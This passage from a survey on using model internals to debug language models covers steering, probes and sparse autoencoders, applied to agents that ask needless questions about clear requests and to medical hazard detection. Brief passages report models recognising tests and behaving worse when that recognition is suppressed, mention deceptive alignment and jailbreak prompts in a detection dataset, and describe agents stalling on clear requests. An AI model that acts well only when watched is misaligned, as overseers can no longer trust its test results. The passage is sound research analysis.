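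Needless first questions did not have such a simple cause. To look for one, researchers had to compare cases where a model asked a question about a clear request with cases where it acted on one, and only five of 13 model families did both. Four of them asked needless questions on 84 to 90 percent of clear requests, and the fifth, Microsoft's Phi-4, on 36 percent.

For each layer, the researchers trained a probe at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model was about to ask. The probes were nearly perfect, but for one model a classifier that saw only the content of the prompt did almost as well, so this proved little. They then used the probe's direction for an intervention. On prompts where the model was about to ask needlessly, they changed the activation's position along that direction and left everything else alone. The milder version moved it to the average for prompts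 on which the model acted, and the stronger version moved it past that average by the full distance between the two groups. They chose the layer and the strength on training examples, then tested once on new ones:

| Model | Depth of the layer in the network | Needless questions removed, stronger change | Milder change | Random direction, milder change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 97% | 20% | 0% |
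| gemma-2-2b | 81% | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 95% | 16% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 100% | 75% | 0% |

In Qwen, 95 percent of the patched replies acted on the right item, so the replies that changed were not just damaged text. But the contrast with random directions is weaker than it looks in the third column, because the researchers tested random directions only with the milder change. That change hardly moves the activation along a random direction, where the two groups of prompts have nearly the same average. The fair comparison is between the last two columns, where the located direction removed 12 to 20 percent of the questions in four families. It is still unknown whether a random push as large as the stronger change would also stop the questions.

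As a more demanding control, the researchers calculated a "style" direction from the difference between instructing a model always to ask and instructing it never to ask. With the milder change in Qwen, the style direction removed 5 of 74 needless questions, compared with 15 for the located direction. In gemma, the style direction removed all 76, compared with 9 for the located direction. So the search had found a direction that works in gemma, but not the best one.

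### A model that represents the request as clear and asks anyway

To test whether the model asked needless questions because it represented the requests as ambiguous, Zavattari and colleagues trained a second probe to detect ambiguity from the activations. In four of the five families, the probe classified the requests that prompted needless questions as clear almost as confidently as it did the requests on which the model acted. The direction for ambiguity was also nearly perpendicular to the direction for asking.

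The researchers also intervened on the activation in Qwen and gemma. Pushing it towards "clear" removed at most one needless question out of 74 in Qwen and none out of 76 in gemma. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" on requests where the model had acted produced no questions in 13 attempts in Qwen and one in 12 in gemma. These last samples are small enough to hide a real effect, and the evidence for the other two model families comes only from probes. Still, all the evidence suggests that these models have the right information about the request but don't use it to decide whether to ask.

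Unlike in the other four families, the probe's reading on Phi-4's needless questions was much closer to the boundary between clear and ambiguous, so those questions seem to reflect uncertainty. The internal explanation was most useful here, because the failure looks the same from the outside in all five families. Training the model to recognise ambiguity better, which is the natural response, might help Phi-4, but the other four already recognise it well.

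The researchers also used the two probes as a switch, steering Qwen only when one probe read "clear" and the other read "about to ask". In three runs of 200 new scenarios each, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. A line in the system prompt telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions made things slightly worse in every run. Steering also made the model act on a few more of the ambiguous requests when it should have asked (for example, 11 instead of 8 out of about 100). In an agent that sends or deletes things, a few such mistakes could matter more than many needless questions. In gemma, with the same switch, steering with the style direction worked better than with the located one, so the switch was the more dependable part of the repair.

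### Training only the located layers

Steering needs extra software every time the model runs, so the researchers also tried to build the correction into the weights. They trained small sets of added weights on the supervisor's corrections and on examples of good replies to preserve. One version trained only the layers around the one they had located. The other trained every layer on the same data, which amounts to ordinary imitation training.

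To pass, a version had to halve the supervisor's interventions, halve the supervisor's total burden, lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions, and lose no more than 5 points on a short test of general ability. The researchers fixed these conditions in advance. The table shows how many runs passed:

| Model | Located layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
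| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Training all of Qwen's layers made it drop too many legitimate questions and repeat questions the user had already answered. The missing text had caused the same repetition earlier, but this time the text was present and the cause was in the weights. Training only the located layers avoided both problems. The results were reversed in Gemma and Mistral-Nemo, where the models trained on the located layers asked far too few questions. Gemma stopped asking altogether, even when the request was ambiguous.

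Some of the failures depended on how the researchers measured success. The supervisor's burden was:

burden = (episodes watched + 2 × interventions) / all episodes

Phi-4 initially made relatively few mistakes, so most of its burden came from the simulated supervisor watching it, and that watching decreases slowly as the supervisor regains trust. In one run that didn't pass, training the located layers cut the failures from 28 to 10, which would have satisfied an engineer who counted only failures, but the burden fell by only 28 percent.

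A further experiment suggests that a narrow edit can go wrong because training the layer where a decision can be changed is not always enough to teach the model when to change it. With three layers trained, Gemma did not learn the corrections. With 8 to 12, it learned never to ask. It learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones only when 18 of its 26 layers were trained. Qwen learned this with 8 of its 36 layers trained.

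The researchers hoped to predict from the search which kind of training would work. The located direction was nearly perpendicular to the style direction in Qwen but overlapped with it in gemma, so they predicted that local training would succeed in models like Qwen. But in OLMo-3, which had the least overlap of all, local training failed and training all the layers succeeded. They then wrote down a second rule, based on the located layer's depth in the network. The two rules led to opposite predictions for Phi-4, and the first run contradicted both. The researchers had agreed to stop if their rules failed, so they did not fit a third rule to the same five families. For a sixth family, an engineer would have to try both local training and training all the layers, and compare the results.

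## Comparison with prompting, retraining and other simpler fixes

Zavattari and colleagues compared their internal repair with ordinary training and with adding a line to the prompt. Many interpretability studies do not include such comparisons. Orgad and colleagues call this "grading on a curve", because researchers compare internal methods only with each other, even though an engineer could often rewrite the prompt or fine-tune the model instead.

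### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The task was to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Prompting used an instruction to include the concept, written by another language model. Fine-tuning used 72 example answers per concept. Steering used directions from SAEs, probes and differences between averages.

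A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a method can't score well by just repeating "Golden Gate Bridge". A separate test measured how well some of the methods detect a concept in text. It used AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it (0.5 is chance).

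| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small change to the activations (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Low-rank adaptation | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained both to detect and to steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
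| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored about 0.7 in the smaller model and 1.07 in the larger one, while SAE features scored below 0.2 in both. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' low scores partly to their labels, which were written by a language model and often described single words instead of broader ideas.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested that explanation by labelling features with human data. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through Gemma 2 9B and matched each feature to the tag (such as "baseball") whose posts activated it most often. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Steering came close to AxBench's score for low-rank adaptation on several sites, but prompting still did better.

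The comparison slightly favors the SAEs. AxBench sampled its concepts from the whole list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen selected their best matches. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels. An engineer with enough tagged examples to choose a feature this way could also use them for fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for research than in products.

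Both studies tested adding a topic on request, which chat models learn to do in training. Removing a fault with a prompt may be harder. In Zavattari and colleagues' tests, telling the agent not to ask needless questions made it ask slightly more of them.

### Google DeepMind's negative results for SAEs

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on the practical task of detecting prompts in which the user wants to do harm. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's rules), and none of the jailbreaks in the test appeared in training. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

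An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both the training data and the new prompts. Detectors using about 20 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. The team had expected these detectors to generalize best, because using only a few features would give them less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even a linear probe did worse when given the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

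SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a detector could have learned that difference instead of harmfulness. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simpler methods could identify such flaws about as well, and that adding SAEs to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve performance. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising SAE results kept disappearing when compared with a strong enough simple method.

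Marks, the lead author of the SHIFT paper, objected to one conclusion from the DeepMind test. He expects even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe there, because the task doesn't let anyone use the features' meanings. He would have a person discard the irrelevant features, as SHIFT does. He has also become more cautious about SHIFT, because deleting gendered words did well on the task used to test it.

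The DeepMind result is weak evidence against using a model's internals, since the probe that outperformed the sparse autoencoder (SAE) also reads activations. It shows that an engineer with labelled examples of a failure should try a probe before training an SAE.

### Errors that a probe can detect but steering can't fix

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested internal repairs on a medical task. A model read 400 patient messages and case descriptions and had to flag the 144 that physicians had judged hazardous, for example because of a drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of them, but a linear probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

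The researchers tried three interventions on Qwen and one on Steerling-8B, a model with 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. The two steering directions were the average activation on detected hazards minus the average on missed ones. The table gives the best result for each intervention, with random concepts as a control:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
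|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 SAE features set to their level in detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best intervention left 76 percent of the missed hazards uncorrected. It probably did better than chance, since a random direction at half the strength corrected three and lost nine. The comparison excludes harmless cases that steering turned into false alarms.

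The gap of 53 percentage points that Basu and colleagues report between the model's knowledge and its actions is unreliable, because it subtracts the share of hazards flagged from an AUROC, which is a different kind of quantity. The program that scored the answers also searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved version counted 105 of the 144 hazards as flagged by Qwen. About half of the hazards originally labelled as missed had therefore been flagged, and the researchers had used those labels to calculate the steering directions.

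The probe may also have had an easier task than the model. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A probe that could only tell physician-written cases from real messages would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

Basu and colleagues suggest that the SAE features failed completely because later layers compensated for the change. Another possible explanation is that changing 20 features barely altered the activation, since their SAE had an average of 1,455 features active on each token.

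Even with better measurements, a readable signal need not be a usable one. Suppose two entries of an activation are:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Suppose two activations in a network are x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the signal, such as "this is a hazard", and n is something unrelated, such as the length of the message. A probe can recover the signal exactly by calculating x₁ − x₂, which gives it the direction (1, −1). But when the signal grows, only x₁ changes, so the direction for steering is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction also lowers x₂, which may affect later layers as if the message were shorter. Subtracting the average activations without the signal from the average with it gives (1, 0), provided that n has the same average in both groups. This may be why the difference between averages steered better than the probe in AxBench, although the two methods detected concepts equally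 well.

The model may also not use the signal for the decision in question. If a later component reads direction r, then steering with strength a along direction v changes what it reads by:

a(r · v)

This is zero when the two directions are perpendicular, no matter how accurately a probe can read v. Zavattari and colleagues found something similar in agents that represented a request as clear but asked about it anyway.

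Basu and colleagues suggest still using the probe to flag cases for a person to review, which doesn't require changing the model's answers. They did not test retraining but think it might succeed where steering failed.

### How much of a network to explain

Results like these have contributed to a dispute about whether researchers should try to understand whole networks. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against trying in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of the detail, probably including rare cases, where many of the dangers lie.

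They also cite the field's record. DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the parts the researchers found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Their example of maps of influential pixels is weaker evidence about this approach, because such maps don't locate anything inside the network.

The argument about length is stronger against explaining a whole model than against debugging, where the engineer has one failure to explain. The argument about rare cases applies to both, since many failures are rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour an internal method, representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons for properties such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. An engineer who steers a model with a difference between averages is doing something similar.

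Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues, describes near-complete reverse engineering as still far out of reach, because sparse autoencoders leave persistent errors, networks compensate for interventions, and agents now act over many steps with outside tools. The team recommends measuring a project's progress on an objective task. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and turning to more complex ones only when these fail. The team would judge ambitious projects by the same kind of practical results.

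One objection is that nobody can plan for the most important discoveries this way. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau's similar argument that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful.

Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse transformers gives more concrete support for seeking full understanding, because tracing a complete circuit revealed an error that nobody had noticed. Nanda's team acknowledges progress on such models but sees no sign that they will become cheap enough to compete with the most capable systems.

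Orgad and colleagues propose judging a study by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action works. For steering, that means testing whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) improves a model's refusals more than a good prompt or a small adapter does. They accept that exploratory work can be valuable without an immediate use. They cite Stephen Casper, who argues that weak evaluation holds back the development of practical tools.

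Another engineering objection is that reverse-engineering large models takes too much labour. Proposing a mechanism is much like writing a program that reproduces the network's behaviour, which computer scientists have long found hard to automate for large problems. If people can do it only for small tasks, success on those tasks is weak evidence that the approach will work on large models. Automated investigators such as Anthropic's may reduce the labour, but someone still has to test the explanations they propose.

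### What each fix costs

The table compares typical cases, and an unusual failure could change any of the entries.

| Fix | Access | Labour | Computing cost and speed | Side effects | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | Text only | Writing and testing | Minutes, plus a longer prompt on every request | Other answers may change, and users may get round it | Which wording matters |
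| Fine-tuning | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Collecting good examples | Minutes to days, depending on the model | Possible changes anywhere | Which examples are enough |
| Probe as an alarm | Activations | Labelling examples | Very little | False alarms, but the same answers | Which inputs are risky |
| Steering | Activations at every run | Contrasting examples and tuning | Little per run | Less fluent text, changed good answers | A direction that controls the behaviour |
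| Local weight edit | Weights | Finding the place and the right output | Seconds for one edit, longer for the search | Damage to related facts, which can build up | A place where a change works |
| Circuit analysis, then repair | Weights and activations | Days to months of expert work | Seconds for estimates, up to days for exact searches | Those of the chosen repair | A mechanism that may predict other failures |

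The choice of fix often depends on how much access a developer has to the model. A company that uses a model over the internet usually can't read its activations, so it can only change its prompts, use a fine-tuning service or change the software around the model.

Fine-tuning data can be cheap. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per generated example, or under a cent for the 144 examples they used per concept. Data for a medical model would cost far more, because experts would have to check it. Some internal methods also need little compute if someone else has already trained the sparse autoencoder. Jørgensen and Hansen could label and test features for most sites within a day on a single machine.

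A simple calculation supports trying the cheap fixes first. Suppose a simple fix costs c and works with probability p, while an internal investigation costs C and always works. Trying the simple fix first costs, on average:

c + (1 − p)C

Trying a new prompt before an internal investigation saves time on average if c < pC, where c is the time needed to write and test the prompt, p is its chance of success, and C is the time the investigation would take. If the prompt takes an hour and the investigation takes 40, the prompt is worth trying first even if it has only a 5 percent chance of success. Internal investigations don't always work, which can strengthen the case for the prompt. The calculation applies only if the engineer can tell whether the prompt worked.

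### When an internal explanation is worth the cost

That assumption fails when a model behaves differently under test. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a misalignment rate of 0 percent, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Google DeepMind recounts that when Anthropic's researchers steered against this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Prompting or retraining the model until it passed the original tests would have achieved nothing, since it already passed them. This is the clearest case for internal methods, although steering can itself cause bad behaviour. The steering also needed very little explanation of the model's internals, since the best direction came from one pair of contrasting prompts and SAEs did not improve on it.

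Internal methods can also help when no data separates the failure from good behaviour. Marks thinks that most of interpretability's value lies in such cases. In the case SHIFT dealt with, the biased training data could not separate gender from profession, but a person reading the features could. Kantamneni and Engels mention another example, in which labelled data was scarce and removing SAE features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Smith and colleagues consider such successes somewhat niche. One person who replied to Marks also doubts that the problem will arise often, because a team with time for interpretability could spend it on collecting better data. The doctor failure is not such a case, because stories about female doctors are easy to write.

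In a third case, nobody can yet describe the failure, so there are no labelled examples for training a probe. Nanda's team still considers SAEs powerful for this kind of discovery, but recommends building a dataset once there is something definite to study. Simpler searches are also worth trying for discovery. Marks notes that searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative in the exercise where teams had to find a model's hidden objective.

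The evidence is weakest for failures that return after retraining. Barez and colleagues warn that safety training based on a model's behaviour is not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. That is a reason to look for the cause inside the model, but it doesn't show that an internal repair would last longer. Fine-tuning erased many of the AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, and much of the knowledge that PISCES removed came back after further training. An engineer whose fix keeps failing should therefore compare an internal repair with another round of retraining by putting both models through the same further training.
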